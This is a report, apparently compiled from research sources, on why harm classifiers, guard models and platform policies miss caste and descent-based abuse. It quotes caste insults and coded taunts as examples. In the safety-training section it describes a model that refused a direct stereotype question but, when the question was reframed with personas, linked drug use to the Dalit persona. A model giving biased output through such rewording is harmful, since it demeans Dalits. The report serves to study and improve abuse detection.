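# How harm classifiers and safety training miss caste and descent-based abuse

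## Descent-based discrimination and the filters meant to catch abuse

Descent-based discrimination is unequal treatment of people because of an inherited status, often one tied to an occupation. Caste in South Asia is the best-known form. Comparable systems exist in Japan, Yemen and much of Africa, and migrants have brought caste to Britain, North America and the Gulf. Insults and threats based on descent also circulate online, where platforms and AI companies depend on automated filters to find abuse in far more text than people could read.

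In *Caste-hate speech*, a study for the advocacy group International Dalit Solidarity Network, Shanmugavelan (2021) observed that international work against hate speech had increasingly addressed race, gender and sexual orientation but mostly overlooked caste. Whether automated filters have the same gap depends partly on how a filter turns text into a decision and partly on the markers of caste, which are often not visible.

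### A status fixed at birth

In the United Nations' *Report of the Special Rapporteur on minority issues* (2016), Rita Izsák identifies four features that caste and similar systems share. People are born into a status and keep it for life. Their status confines them to certain work, and the lowest groups get the tasks that others consider polluting, such as sweeping, removing dead animals and cleaning excreta from dry latrines. Others keep these groups at a distance because they believe contact with them is polluting. Finally, custom forbids or restricts marriage and even shared meals between groups, and those who defy it risk violence. Marriage within the group (endogamy) does much to sustain the other three features, since after a few generations of free intermarriage nobody could say with confidence who belonged to which group.

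Izsák cites an estimate of more than 250 million people affected worldwide. This is probably a minimum, because India's Scheduled Castes alone number over 201 million in official data, and that count excludes Dalit Muslims and Christians.

UN Women's *Women belonging to communities discriminated against based on work and descent* (2025) covers Roma in Europe and the Quilombola of Latin America as well as Dalits. Roma are also an ethnic minority, so a rule about ethnicity can protect them. Abuse is harder for a filter to catch when its targets share the language, religion and general appearance of their abusers.

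### Varna, jati and the categories of Indian law

The English word "caste" can refer to either a varna or a jati. A varna is one of four broad ranks in the Hindu tradition: Brahmins (priests), Kshatriyas (rulers and warriors), Vaishyas (traders) and Shudras (labourers and artisans). A jati is the community a person is born into and, by custom, marries within. There are thousands of jatis, many of them confined to one region or language. As Shanmugavelan notes, people use the two words interchangeably in everyday talk. But anyone compiling a vocabulary for a filter needs four entries for the varnas and thousands for the jatis.

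Dalits stand outside the four varnas. "Dalit" is the self-chosen name of communities that others treated as "untouchable". The word originally meant broken or crushed, and it has since become a term of political assertion. People who leave Hinduism can still face caste prejudice, which persists among South Asian Christians and Muslims.

"Scheduled Caste" is a legal term for communities on official lists whose members qualify for reservation, India's system of quotas in education, public jobs and legislatures. Their quotas are 84 of the 543 seats in the lower house of parliament and 15 per cent of central government posts, according to figures India's delegation gave a UN committee in August 2026 (UN Geneva, *Experts of the Committee on the Elimination of Racial Discrimination Welcome its First Dialogue*, 2026). Scheduled Tribes, which are indigenous communities, have a separate list and smaller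 quotas. "Other Backward Classes" is another official category, for communities that the state regards as disadvantaged but that mostly did not suffer untouchability.

These categories overlap but are not identical. A committee member told the same meeting that under a Supreme Court judgment of 24 March 2026, a person who converts to another religion immediately loses Scheduled Caste status, and asked what this meant for Dalits who become Christian or Muslim. Neighbours may still regard such a person as a Dalit, and so may people looking for someone to insult. The lists also change with politics. In June 2026 the West Bengal assembly removed 77 Muslim communities from the state's list of Other Backward Classes.

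Researchers who test AI systems have to simplify all this. *DECASTE*, a 2025 study of caste stereotypes in language models by Vijayaraghavan, Vosoughi and colleagues, uses five groups. It treats Shudras as mostly Other Backward Classes and puts Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes together under "Dalits". This is workable for an experiment, but it merges indigenous peoples with communities that have a different history and often face different insults.

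### Burakumin, Osu, Haratin and Muhamasheen

Burakumin are Japanese people who face discrimination because they descend from former outcaste communities or live in those communities' districts. An 1871 edict abolished outcaste status, but prejudice in work, education and marriage continued. The Buraku population is 1.2 million by official figures, according to Izsák, and close to 3 million by unofficial ones.

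The Osu of south-eastern Nigeria descend from people whom Igbo communities dedicated to local deities and forced to live at the edge of the village. A 1950s law abolished the status, but Osu families still face exclusion, especially when they try to marry.

Most present-day victims of slavery in Mauritania are Haratin, a group that others regard as a "slave caste". The Haratin make up 40 to 60 per cent of the country's population, so the targets of this kind of abuse are not always a small minority.

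The Muhamasheen of Yemen, whose name means "marginalised ones", work mainly as street sweepers, rubbish collectors and drain cleaners. Nobody has counted them, and estimates of their number run from 500,000 to 3.5 million.

### The word "descent" in international law

No UN human rights treaty is specifically about caste, so the claim that international law forbids caste discrimination rests largely on the word "descent" in the *International Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Racial Discrimination* (1965). Article 1 defines racial discrimination as unequal treatment based on "race, colour, descent, or national or ethnic origin" that is meant to impair people's equal enjoyment of human rights or has that effect. The convention has 182 member countries, according to The Free Press Journal's *India faces UN criticism over treatment of minorities, tribal groups*. The Committee on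 the Elimination of Racial Discrimination (CERD), a panel of 18 independent experts, monitors the convention.

General Recommendation 29 (CERD, 2002) interprets discrimination based on descent to include discrimination based on "caste and analogous systems of inherited status". It also lists signs by which a government can recognise an affected community. Most are material, such as segregated housing and water sources, debt bondage, or the inability to give up an inherited trade, but one is a way of talking: "dehumanizing discourses referring to pollution or untouchability".

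The recommendation also fills a gap in the treaty's provisions on speech. Article 4 of the convention condemns propaganda about the superiority of one race, or of people of one colour or ethnic origin, but does not mention descent. It covers descent only indirectly, by outlawing incitement to "racial discrimination", which Article 1 defines to include discrimination based on descent. In the recommendation, CERD explicitly asked states to act against ideas of caste superiority and inferiority, and against incitement to discrimination or violence, including on the internet.

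Two of the governments most affected reject this reading. India's delegation told the committee in August 2026 that "descent" should not include caste and that General Recommendation 29 was unacceptable. CERD replied in its *Concluding observations on the combined twentieth and twenty-first periodic reports of India* (2026) that Article 1 fully covers caste. A day after the findings came out, News On AIR (2026) reported the government's complaint that the committee tended to exceed the convention's mandate.

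Japan takes a similar position on Burakumin. In 2014 the committee regretted that Japan excluded Burakumin from the convention's protection on grounds of descent (International Dalit Solidarity Network, 2014). In its *Concluding observations on the combined tenth and eleventh periodic reports of Japan* (2018), CERD again asked Japan to recognise them and also regretted that no Japanese law defines who Burakumin are. ERD Net (2025), a network of Japanese non-governmental organisations, was still pressing the government to change its interpretation.

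India and the committee disagree more about the committee's remit than about whether caste discrimination is wrong, since India's constitution forbids it and abolishes untouchability. But because two large states say that "descent" does not cover caste, a company that borrows the word from UN documents for its rules against abuse still has to spell out whether those rules cover caste.

### Reading a hidden status

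Caste is rarely visible, so people infer it from surnames, home districts, family trades, accents or relatives, and ask if those fail. In one case that Shanmugavelan collected, a priest at a Hindu temple in Britain publicly questioned a doctoral student, who worked part-time supervising the car park, about their caste. The student refused to answer, so the priest made enquiries, found out the student's caste, and from then on called the student by a caste name in front of others.

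Izsák reports that employers in Japan commonly hired detectives to look into applicants' origins, and that professionals with access to family registers allegedly sold the information. Akuzawa (2024), in *Changing Buraku Discrimination in Contemporary Japan*, found that after access to the registers was restricted, investigators turned to comparing a person's current or permanent address with lists of Buraku locations. As a result, people without Buraku ancestry now avoid living in those districts for fear of being taken for Burakumin.

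For a filter, the most important feature of descent-based abuse is its indirectness. Racist abuse can be indirect too, but it often names a group that appears in every list of protected groups. Descent-based abuse may contain only a surname, a place or a trade, each an ordinary word in nearly every other sentence. The writer and the target both infer the abusive meaning, but an outside reader or a classifier may not.

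Surnames are also unreliable clues to caste. To test language models with names alone, Vijayaraghavan and colleagues had a model extract links between surnames and castes from Wikipedia pages, then checked the results by hand and against government lists. They had to discard surnames associated with different castes in different regions, as well as common surnames not tied to any particular caste. A filter that treated every surname as evidence of caste would therefore often be wrong, and when it was right, it would have produced the information the priest wanted.

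### The layers between a post and its readers

Platforms and AI companies use several kinds of protection, usually in combination. An invented example helps show where each can fail. Under a photograph of a new graduate, somebody comments, "Your grandfather's broom is waiting for you." The comment is a coded reference to the graduate's caste, through the sweeping that custom assigned to the graduate's ancestors, but it contains no slur and names no caste.

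The first filter is a platform's written policy, which lists protected characteristics. These are traits, such as race or religion, for which users may not attack one another. If the list omits caste, a comment attacking someone's caste may break no rule, or only a vaguer one about bullying.

A harm classifier is a program that applies the rules at scale by scoring text for abuse or danger and flagging any that scores above a set threshold. Developers train it on examples that people have labelled as harmful or harmless, and it picks up the patterns that separate the two. The broom comment contains no obscenity, threat or group name, so it will probably score low unless the training examples included similar remarks labelled by people who understood them.

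Guard models, which do a similar job for chatbots, are language models trained to judge whether a prompt or an answer breaks a written safety policy. Because the model reads the policy as text, a company can in principle add a sentence about caste without collecting thousands of new examples. But the model still has to recognise that an insult is about caste when it mentions only a broom and someone's grandfather.

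Safety training teaches the language model inside a chatbot to refuse or avoid harmful answers, so a user who asks for an insult about somebody's caste should get a refusal. The wording of the request can matter a great deal. In an illustration in *DECASTE*, a model declined to say whether Dalit or Brahmin employees use drugs. When asked instead to invent a persona from each group and say whose neighbourhood had more drug use, it chose the Dalit persona's.

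Human reviewers handle appeals, user reports and cases the software leaves undecided. They can apply knowledge the software lacks, but only to content that reaches them. No reviewer sees the broom comment if the classifier scores it low and nobody reports it. Even if a user reports it, the reviewer may live on another continent and take it for an odd joke about housework.

Mistakes can thus pass from one layer to the next. If a policy omits caste, the people who label training data have no reason to mark caste abuse, and a classifier trained on their labels learns to treat such abuse as harmless.

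### From a score to a decision

A classifier typically gives each post a score between 0 and 1, and the company chooses the threshold at which it acts. If the broom comment scores 0.35, it stays up under a threshold of 0.5. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 would catch it, along with every harmless post that scores between 0.3 and 0.5. Many systems use two thresholds, one for automatic removal and a lower one for sending a post to a reviewer. Guard models also need a threshold when their output is based on a probability.

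The consequences of the choice depend on how rare abuse is. Suppose 10 of 1,000 posts are hateful. A filter catches 8 of them and lets through 2, which are misses, or false negatives. It also wrongly flags 5 per cent of the 990 harmless posts, giving about 50 false flags, or false positives. Only 8 of its roughly 58 flags, about 14 per cent, are right, even though it catches four-fifths of the hateful posts and clears 95 per cent of the harmless ones.

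A stricter threshold might catch 6 hateful posts and wrongly flag 10 harmless ones. The table compares the two settings with a filter that flags nothing.

| Setting | Caught | Misses | False flags | Share of flags that are right | All posts judged correctly | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold | 8 | 2 | 50 | 14% | 94.8% | 0.60 |
| Higher threshold | 6 | 4 | 10 | 38% | 98.6% | 0.73 |
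| Flags nothing | 0 | 10 | 0 | none raised | 99.0% | 0.50 |

The useless filter judges the most posts correctly because almost all posts are harmless. Researchers therefore often report macro-F1, the equally weighted average of the classes' F1 scores. A class's F1 score is twice the number of posts correctly placed in it, divided by that doubled number plus the number of posts wrongly placed in it or wrongly left out of it. At the lower threshold, the hateful class scores 16 / (16 + 50 + 2), or 0.24, and the harmless class scores 1,880 / (1,880 + 50 + 2), or 0.97, so macro-F1 is 0.60.

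The higher threshold gives a better macro-F1 here, but the better setting depends on what a platform does with the flags. A platform that sends flagged posts to reviewers may accept 50 false flags to find two more hateful posts, but one that deletes them automatically may not, particularly if the false flags are on posts by Dalits describing abuse they have received.

Macro-F1 also depends on the share of posts in the test that are hateful. If half of the 1,000 posts were hateful and the first filter's error rates stayed the same, it would catch 400 hateful posts and wrongly flag 25 others. Then 94 per cent of its flags would be right, and its macro-F1 would be 0.87. A high score on a collection rich in abuse is therefore weak evidence of how well a filter will work on a platform where abuse is rare.

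Macro-F1 also does not show which groups a filter fails to protect. Suppose that 2 of the 10 hateful posts in the first example are caste abuse, and that these are the 2 the filter misses. The filter still catches 80 per cent of hateful posts and its macro-F1 is still 0.60, but it catches no caste abuse. Macro-F1 gives equal weight to the hateful and harmless classes, not to the groups that hateful posts attack, so only a separate count for caste would reveal the failure.

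## What courts and field studies record as caste abuse

Researchers need a list of the caste abuse a filter should catch before they can count what it misses. Most of that list comes from interviews with people who receive the abuse. Indian court rulings add a smaller but more exact part, because judges have to explain why particular words could or could not be an offence.

### Abuse as its targets describe it

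Kain, Narayan and colleagues (2021) interviewed 12 scholars and activists, most of them Dalits, for *Online caste-hate speech*, a study for India's Centre for Internet and Society. Two lived abroad, in the United States and Austria. The researchers chose people with a public profile, so the interviews show what forms the abuse takes but not how common each form is. The centre discloses that it receives research grants from Facebook, one of the platforms it examines.

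Shanmugavelan had published the International Dalit Solidarity Network's report nine months earlier. It reviews treaties, policies and news reports, and draws on interviews of up to 90 minutes with activists, experts and platform staff, mainly in South Asia, Europe and the United States. The two reports agree on most points, but they are not independent. Shanmugavelan reviewed the Indian report and wrote its preface, and the Dalit activist Beena Pallical took part in both.

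Courts and field studies both record taunts about reservation. Abusers call Dalits "quota" people to suggest that they did not earn their education or jobs. Kain and colleagues cite a 2019 study by the activist group Equality Labs, in which 40 per cent of the casteist hate speech found on Facebook concerned reservation. In March 2020, a Twitter user wrote that the coronavirus should infect Dalits and Adivasis (indigenous peoples) first, since they demanded reservation in everything. One activist told Shanmugavelan that any debate about reservation is caste-hate speech. A filter built on that view would flag a good deal of ordinary Indian political debate, though the view is understandable from someone tired of defending a constitutional right.

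Several of the Indian respondents said strangers told them to go back where they came from, meaning to the work of their caste. A respondent from a tribal community was told to go back to the jungle. In Bangladesh, a young man from a leather-working community announced on Facebook that he was starting an online business. Commenters called him a cobbler's son and told him to mend shoes on the street.

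Other abuse draws on the idea of pollution. In Pakistan, a social media user wrote that Covid-19 would spread faster among Dalits because they were dirty and ate dead animals, and advised others to keep their distance. The post presents the old rule against contact with "untouchables" as public health advice.

Abusers also attack B. R. Ambedkar, the Dalit jurist who led the drafting of India's constitution. One respondent received a stream of hate on Twitter for having "Ambedkar" in a username, and others tagged a second respondent in memes insulting Ambedkar. A filter that recognises the names of caste groups but not the names of people they revere would probably treat this as insults to a dead politician and miss the caste abuse.

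Some insults are everyday words with a local meaning. One Indian respondent said that people in Rajasthan insult members of a gardening caste by calling them the local word for "onion". Another respondent's caste name also means "dirt" in his language. Abusers also merge two or three words into a new insult for a caste. The respondent who gave the onion example thought they did this to escape legal punishment.

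Remarks with no hostile word in them are the hardest for software to detect. Savita Ali, a Dalit lawyer, told Shanmugavelan that colleagues say she does not "look like a Dalit" because her skin is not so dark. A university teacher told Kain and colleagues that people answered his arguments by humiliating him over his surname. Others said that people consistently refused to discuss anything with them but their caste. A filter that scores one post at a time cannot detect that pattern, since each reply may be harmless by itself.

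At the other extreme, TikTok videos from 2019 show young men from dominant castes in Tamil Nadu threatening to kill Dalits. Police in Gujarat charged a man with travelling about 950 kilometres to murder a Dalit lawyer, Devji Maheshwari, after a quarrel over Maheshwari's Facebook posts. An ordinary filter has a fair chance of catching an explicit threat, even if it does not detect the caste motive.

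Shanmugavelan arranges such cases in five levels of severity: discriminatory speech and trolling, indirect discrimination, humiliation, incitement to hatred, and incitement to violence. The underlying definition includes any communication that expresses caste hierarchies, and the report treats boasts about "Brahmin intelligence" as a source of hatred because they imply that others are less intelligent. This breadth makes sense as sociology, but a rule for deleting posts based on the same definition would also cover a marriage advertisement that asks for a spouse of the same caste.

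### Why a job can be an insult

India's Prohibition of Employment as Manual Scavengers and their Rehabilitation Act (2013) strengthened a ban dating from 1993. It forbids employing anyone to clean or carry human excreta by hand from dry latrines, open drains or pits, and sending workers into sewers and septic tanks without protective equipment. In the Act's preamble, Parliament tied the practice to the caste system. A separate law, the Atrocities Act, punishes making a Dalit do this work.

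Telling a Dalit student to go and clean latrines is different from telling a student to become a plumber. The speaker is assigning the student a job because the student's ancestors had to do it, and nobody may lawfully offer that job.

The ban makes this taunt harsher, but mentioning a job is insulting when it implies that a person's birth has settled their occupation, whether or not the job is legal. Mending shoes is legal, and the comment in Bangladesh was still abuse. A filter also cannot treat sanitation words as a warning sign, because the same words appear in job advertisements, union notices and news reports about workers who die in sewers.

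### The offence of insult in Indian law

The Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes (Prevention of Atrocities) Act (1989) criminalises several kinds of speech. Section 3(1)(r) covers deliberate insults and threats made "with intent to humiliate" a member of a Scheduled Caste or Scheduled Tribe. Section 3(1)(s) covers abusing a member "by caste name". Both apply only "within public view" and only if the accused belongs to neither category. The penalty is six months to five years in prison, with a fine. Until 2016, a single clause, (x), covered insults.

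Clause (r) requires caste to be the reason for the insult, but the speaker need not mention caste. Clause (s) requires a caste name. In *Keshaw Mahto @ Keshaw Kumar Mahto v. State of Bihar* (2026), which concerned a quarrel at a village childcare centre, the Supreme Court of India explained that saying the name is not an offence by itself. The speaker must use it as an abuse, or include it in other abuse, with intent to denigrate the caste. A keyword filter cannot distinguish saying a caste name from using it abusively.

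"Public view" means roughly that other people can see or hear the insult, even on private property. In November 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that an insult inside a house without witnesses is not an offence. A 2004 Delhi ruling, which lawyers were still citing before the Delhi High Court (2025), requires the onlookers to be independent of the complainant. Verdictum's *Utterances Not Made In 'Public View' Do Not Attract SC/ST Act Offence* (2026) describes how the Delhi court cleared an officer convicted of abusing a subordinate because the prosecution had not proved public view. Nepal's 2011 law, by contrast, covers untouchability and caste discrimination in private as well as in public.

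The Act also leaves out many of the people in the interviews. The Rajasthani community insulted with the word for "onion" is one of the Other Backward Classes, so these clauses do not protect it. Nor do they protect a Dalit who has lost Scheduled Caste status by becoming a Christian.

### Online posts in court

Parliament wrote the Act before social media existed, so courts first had to decide whether a post is in public view. In the Kerala High Court's *Sooraj V. Sukumar v. State of Kerala* (2022), the head of an online news channel had interviewed the husband and father-in-law of a woman from a Scheduled Tribe and put the interview on YouTube. He used demeaning words about her and more than once called her an "ST". His lawyer cited a 1997 ruling that the victim must be present and argued that she was not. The judge replied that a victim is present each time she opens the video, and found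 enough evidence of an offence to apply the Act's bar on bail before arrest. The court released him on bail a month later (Prasad, 2022, *'Lower Court Was More Concerned With Societal Impact, Not Purpose Of Custody'*).

In *Shajan Skaria v. The State of Kerala* (2024), the Supreme Court of India rejected a charge of caste abuse against the editor of another online channel, who had published a video calling a state legislator a "mafia don" and accusing him of corruption. The legislator held a seat reserved for Scheduled Castes and complained that the editor, knowing this, meant to humiliate him. Two lower courts had found a sufficient case. The Supreme Court read the transcript and found nothing to suggest that caste was the reason for the attack. It said the video was at most defamatory.

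The court then defined humiliation narrowly. An insult counts under clause (r) if it stems from untouchability or reinforces ideas such as upper-caste superiority, purity and pollution. The post about Dalits and Covid-19 would easily qualify. A quota taunt is harder to classify because it concerns a legal benefit, though it usually implies that the target's caste is less able.

Much like a filter, the judges in this case had to work from a text, without direct access to the speaker's motives. The Kerala High Court inferred a caste motive from the recklessness of the allegations and the channel's repeated attacks on the legislator, but the Supreme Court required some sign of it in the material itself. Since senior judges disagreed about one transcript, people who label thousands of short posts for training data will disagree too.

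A 2017 Delhi case, *Gayatri*, failed for another reason. Bar and Bench reported that a woman had published Facebook posts mocking her sister-in-law's caste, the washermen. The judge held that a post could be an offence whatever its privacy settings. But according to The Wire, generalised statements not aimed at specific individuals fell outside the old clause (x). The court quashed the complaint, as the legal research centre CLPR (2021) records. The Act now has a separate offence, clause (u), for promoting hatred or ill will against Scheduled Castes or Tribes.

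An insult made as a joke can degrade a caste even when the person it is aimed at belongs to another one. In the Punjab and Haryana High Court's *Yuvraj Singh v. State of Haryana and another* (2022), a well-known cricketer had called two teammates by the name of a Scheduled Caste during a live Instagram chat. At least one of them did not belong to any Scheduled Caste. His lawyer said that the remark was friendly and that the word alluded to bhang, an intoxicant, and so to drunkenness. The court dropped the charges under the general penal code but kept those under the Atrocities Act, finding that he had used the word pejoratively, according to Bar and Bench's *'Bhangi' remark by Yuvraj Singh*. A filter that looks for an attack on a Dalit individual would miss this kind of insult.

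An Allahabad ruling in July 2026 let a case over a Facebook post continue (SCC Online, *Facebook Post Containing Alleged Casteist Remarks Against MP Chandrashekhar Azad Discloses Prima*, 2026). The original complaint did not quote the casteist words, and investigators had to recover the post. In August, the Chhattisgarh High Court refused to stop a prosecution over Instagram remarks about Ambedkar, leaving their context and intent for trial (LiveLaw, 2026).

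In these rulings on online abuse, judges asked only whether the accusation, if true, would amount to an offence, so none of the rulings is a conviction. They are good evidence of which distinctions matter in law, but a poor source of labels for training a classifier.

### Thinner records outside South Asia

Shanmugavelan consulted organisations in Mauritania, Mauritius and Malaysia, but the report's examples of abuse come from South Asia and its diaspora. For the Osu of Nigeria and the Muhamasheen of Yemen, exclusion from marriage, housing and work is better documented than the wording of insults, especially online.

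The evidence still suggests that a vocabulary of Indian caste abuse would work poorly for other communities. Other Yemenis have long called the Muhamasheen by a word that means "servants", so an outsider could translate the insult correctly and see nothing wrong with it. The name "Osu" itself carries stigma, so telling a family that their son's fiancée is Osu may end the engagement without any rude language.

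Japan also has court records, but under different law. In 2011 an activist shouted old outcaste names through a loudspeaker outside a museum of Buraku history in Nara prefecture, and a video went online. In 2012 the Nara District Court ordered the activist to pay the museum 1.5 million yen for defamation. Defamation law protects an identifiable person or organisation, so the same words about Burakumin in general would probably not have led to damages. Much of the other Japanese evidence concerns lists of Buraku districts, which expose people without necessarily insulting them.

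### Law, platform rules and stigma

A lawyer could object that a list drawn from all these records mixes incompatible standards. A criminal conviction requires proof that the act was intentional, that the victim belongs to a protected group and that the abuse took place in public view, because the accused may go to prison. A platform can remove a post under its own rules without proving any of that. Stigma is broader than either standard and includes the remark about Savita Ali's skin, which no court is likely to punish and few moderators would delete.

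The objection is sound about labels, because a post can be harmful even if its author is acquitted, and it can distress its target without breaking a rule. The video about the Kerala legislator might well violate a platform's harassment policy even though it was not a caste offence. Some lawyers also doubt that the legal test is right even as law. Law and Other Things' *Feminist questions in Danish Khan v. State (Govt. of NCT of Delhi)* argues for revisiting clause (r), under the heading "Public standards, private harms".

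A caste group's offence at a statement also does not establish that the statement is caste abuse. In 2018 Twitter's chief executive, Jack Dorsey, held up a poster in India that read "Smash Brahmanical Patriarchy". Critics called it hate speech, but the Rajasthan High Court rejected a case that accused Dorsey of defaming Brahmins.

For testing a filter, however, a broad list is useful if each example is labelled with the standard it breaks. Testers can then expect the filter to flag a threat, and separately check whether it detects a slight that a platform might choose to leave up. The last column of the table is a judgement based on the cases above, not a measurement.

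| Form of abuse | What a reader must know to recognise it | Do the words alone reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Caste name used as an insult | That the word names a caste, and whether the speaker is identifying or abusing | Sometimes |
| Quota taunt | What reservation is, and whether the remark mocks a person or criticises a policy | Sometimes |
| Reference to inherited work | Which work custom assigned to the target's community | Rarely |
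| Claim of dirt, disease or impure diet | The link between untouchability and pollution | Often, if it names the group |
| Mockery of Ambedkar | What he means to Dalits, and whether the remark is criticism or contempt | Sometimes |
| Everyday word with a local meaning | Regional usage and the target's community | No |
| Backhanded compliment | The stereotype that the compliment assumes | No |
| Boast about one's own caste | The ranking that the boast implies | Rarely |
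| Threat of violence | Nothing for the threat itself, but the target's caste for the motive | Usually |

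## Whether policies and label schemes name caste

People who label training data can choose only from the categories in their guideline. Suppose a labeller in Chennai reads a comment calling Dalits vermin, and the guideline lists race, religion and gender but not caste. The labeller will probably mark it as a general insult, and the classifier will learn to score similar comments the same way. When the company reports how much hate speech it removed, its total will omit this comment, making caste abuse look rarer than it is.

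OpenAI's moderation endpoint is a harm classifier that software developers can use for free. Its "hate" category covers hatred based on race, gender, ethnicity, religion, nationality, sexual orientation, disability status or caste. Hateful content about any other group counts as harassment, and OpenAI gives chess players as an example. If the list omitted caste, an attack on Dalits would count as harassment instead of hate.

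### The lists in force in 2026

Meta, YouTube, X and TikTok all name caste too. Meta's *Hateful Conduct* policy, which applies to Facebook, Instagram and Threads, lists it as one of ten protected characteristics. YouTube's *Hate speech policy* lists it on the same line as ethnicity and race. X's one-sentence rule forbids attacks based on caste and ten other grounds.

TikTok lists tribe as well as caste, so its rule covers Adivasis more plainly than the others do. The company annexed its guidelines, which took effect in September 2025, to its *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026), a filing with the state's attorney general. *Community Guidelines* (2026), an entry on the policy-tracking site Too Long Didn't Read, records TikTok's notice that new guidelines would replace them on 24 September 2026.

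| Scheme | Date of the wording | Caste | Descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Undated | Named | Not named |
| YouTube | Undated; in force in July 2026 | Named, on one line with ethnicity and race | Not named |
| X | Undated; in force in July 2026 | Named | Not named |
| TikTok | September 2025, due for replacement in September 2026 | Named, with tribe listed separately | Not named |
| OpenAI moderation endpoint | Undated; endpoint in service in August 2026 | Named | Not named |

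According to OpenAI's *Moderation* guide, the moderation endpoint accepts images as well as text, but its hate category applies only to text. A developer would therefore get no hate score for the picture in a meme mocking Ambedkar. Other classifiers and guard models, such as Meta's Llama Guard, Google's ShieldGemma and Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety, have their own definitions of harm, which can't be inferred from OpenAI's.

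The missing word "descent" makes little difference to Dalits, but it may matter to Burakumin. Burakumin share a nationality, a language and usually a religion with the people who insult them, so a reviewer can protect them only by deciding that they are a caste. TikTok may treat further characteristics as protected when it has regional information, for example from a local non-governmental organisation, but this is a partial solution that helps communities with an organisation TikTok listens to.

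### How recently the platforms added caste

Kain and colleagues reconstructed the history of these rules from change logs and archived web pages. Facebook entered India in 2006 and added caste to its protected characteristics on 31 August 2018. The earliest archived copy of YouTube's hate speech page, from November 2019, listed caste. Twitter (now X) added it in January 2020. When the study came out in December 2021, the three platforms had named caste for only about two or three years.

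Detailed rules on caste came later still. Facebook added caste to a list of dehumanising comparisons in 2020, removed it the same year without giving a reason, and restored it in January 2021. Twitter restricted slurs against protected groups in October 2018 but did not extend that rule to caste until December 2020. The Future of Free Speech (2023), a research group, found that TikTok's first traceable guidelines, from January 2020, listed ethnicity and nationality but not caste. An archived copy of TikTok's *Community Guidelines* from December 2020 includes caste.

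Many of the forms for reporting posts omitted caste even where the platform's rules covered it. In 2021 Facebook's form let users select caste, but Twitter's still showed an older list without it. YouTube's forms had an option for hateful content but named no characteristics. Although the audio app Clubhouse omitted caste from its guidelines, it let users report a chat room's title as casteist, but not what people said inside.

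In *Caste-based hate speech moderation on Facebook (Meta) and Twitter (X)*, Kumar later found that X's reporting form mentioned caste only under "dehumanisation", so a user reporting a caste slur had to choose an option that did not mention it. X might still remove the post, but it would have trouble counting the report as one about caste.

### Whether "ethnicity" already covers caste

One could argue that a separate entry for caste is unnecessary. Members of a jati see themselves as sharing common ancestors, which is close to many definitions of an ethnic group. Long lists also lead to disputes about which groups are missing.

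The companies' changes to their rules suggest that they did not read the earlier wording as covering caste. YouTube's *FAQs* on an update to its hate speech rules listed ethnicity, race and nationality among the characteristics already protected, then announced that the policy would be extended to caste. TikTok's January 2020 list ended with "any other discrimination", which could have covered almost anything, but TikTok still added caste within the year.

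A stronger reason for naming caste is that labellers otherwise have to decide whether a broader term covers it. A Dalit and the person abusing them may both be Tamil-speaking Hindus from the same town, so a conscientious labeller could well decide that the abuse doesn't concern ethnicity. "Origin" is no clearer, because India's government and the UN committee disagree about whether the related word "descent" includes caste.

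TikTok's *Discrimination, Harassment, and Bullying* rules for advertisers describe caste as one of the characteristics defined by the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and international conventions. The declaration does not contain the word "caste", although it does forbid distinctions based on social origin and birth.

An open-ended clause works better alongside a named list than in place of one. Google's *Hate speech* policy names caste and then adds any other characteristic "associated with systemic discrimination or marginalization". This could protect the Osu even if nobody at Google had heard of them when the company wrote the rule. But a labeller applying the clause has to accept that the group is marginalised, and people who think reservation gives Dalits an unfair advantage may not. Kain and colleagues contend that the platforms' Indian moderators tend to come from upper castes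 and often overlook caste discrimination. If so, a less specific rule leaves more to those moderators' views.

### How the rules apply to particular insults

A policy that names caste covers every caste, so insulting Brahmins for being Brahmins breaks the same rules as insulting Dalits for being Dalits. Shanmugavelan's definition of caste-hate speech, by contrast, depends on the hierarchy between castes. Meta distinguishes attacks on people from attacks on concepts or institutions, which it generally allows. The poster that Twitter's chief executive held up in 2018, which called for smashing "Brahmanical patriarchy", would probably count as an attack on an institution.

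Meta also lists one specific form of caste abuse, "references to Dalits as menial laborers", in its more serious tier of violations, alongside Blackface and Holocaust denial. Telling a Dalit student to clean latrines clearly falls under this. The comment about the grandfather's broom should too, but a reviewer first has to realise that it is about a Dalit. Reviewers spend an average of 30 to 40 seconds on each post, according to research that Kumar cites.

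According to Kain and colleagues, the August 2021 version of the policy also covered members of Scheduled Castes and "lower castes" generally. Under the current version, a reviewer has to decide whether a similar taunt about another community's inherited trade is close enough to the example. Read literally, the example also covers a news report about Dalits who clean sewers, but Meta makes an exception for people who repeat hateful speech to condemn or report it, if their intention is clear.

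Meta now treats insults about dirtiness as less serious than it used to, even though people used the idea of pollution to justify untouchability. An earlier version of its policy put comparisons with filth, including claims that a group has bad hygiene, in the more serious tier. When Meta rewrote its "hate speech" policy as "hateful conduct", it moved "dirtiness" to the second tier, with insults such as ugliness and uselessness, and dropped a clause about accusing protected groups of spreading the coronavirus. Meta bans content in both tiers, so the Pakistani post about dirty Dalits and Covid-19 would probably still break its rules. TikTok forbids describing a protected group as contagious, a rule that fits that post almost exactly.

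It is less clear how the policies treat taunts about quotas. TikTok allows users to discuss public policies that affect protected groups as long as they avoid hateful attacks, so it would permit an argument against reservation but perhaps not a jibe at a "quota doctor". Meta explicitly allows criticism of immigration policy but has no similar sentence about quotas. Its ban on calls to deny a protected group "access to economic entitlements" could even cover a demand to abolish reservation, if read literally. But Meta's more serious tier exempts attacks on less than half of a group, which might exclude abuse aimed only at Dalits who hold reserved posts.

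Meta says it sometimes treats certain words as stand-ins for a protected characteristic, "based on local nuance". This provision is the most relevant to coded references because it would let a reviewer treat "quota" or "broom" as a reference to caste. The policy does not list these words, so outsiders cannot check whether any of them stand for caste.

The rules also differ on insults aimed at someone outside the group they name, as when the cricketer called his teammates by a caste name. YouTube forbids shouting at someone that a protected group are pests, whether or not that person belongs to the group. An earlier version of Meta's policy had a sentence applying a similar principle to slurs, but the current version omits it.

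Milder remarks may not break any rule that requires removal. TikTok leaves up stereotypes and insinuations that "may demean" a protected group, but keeps them out of its main recommendation feed and restricts them by age. It would probably do the same with the remark that Savita Ali does not look like a Dalit, if it detected the remark. Anyone testing TikTok's filters would have to record reduced reach as a separate outcome, because counting only deletions would make a restricted remark look like one the filters had missed.

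### What happened to reported posts

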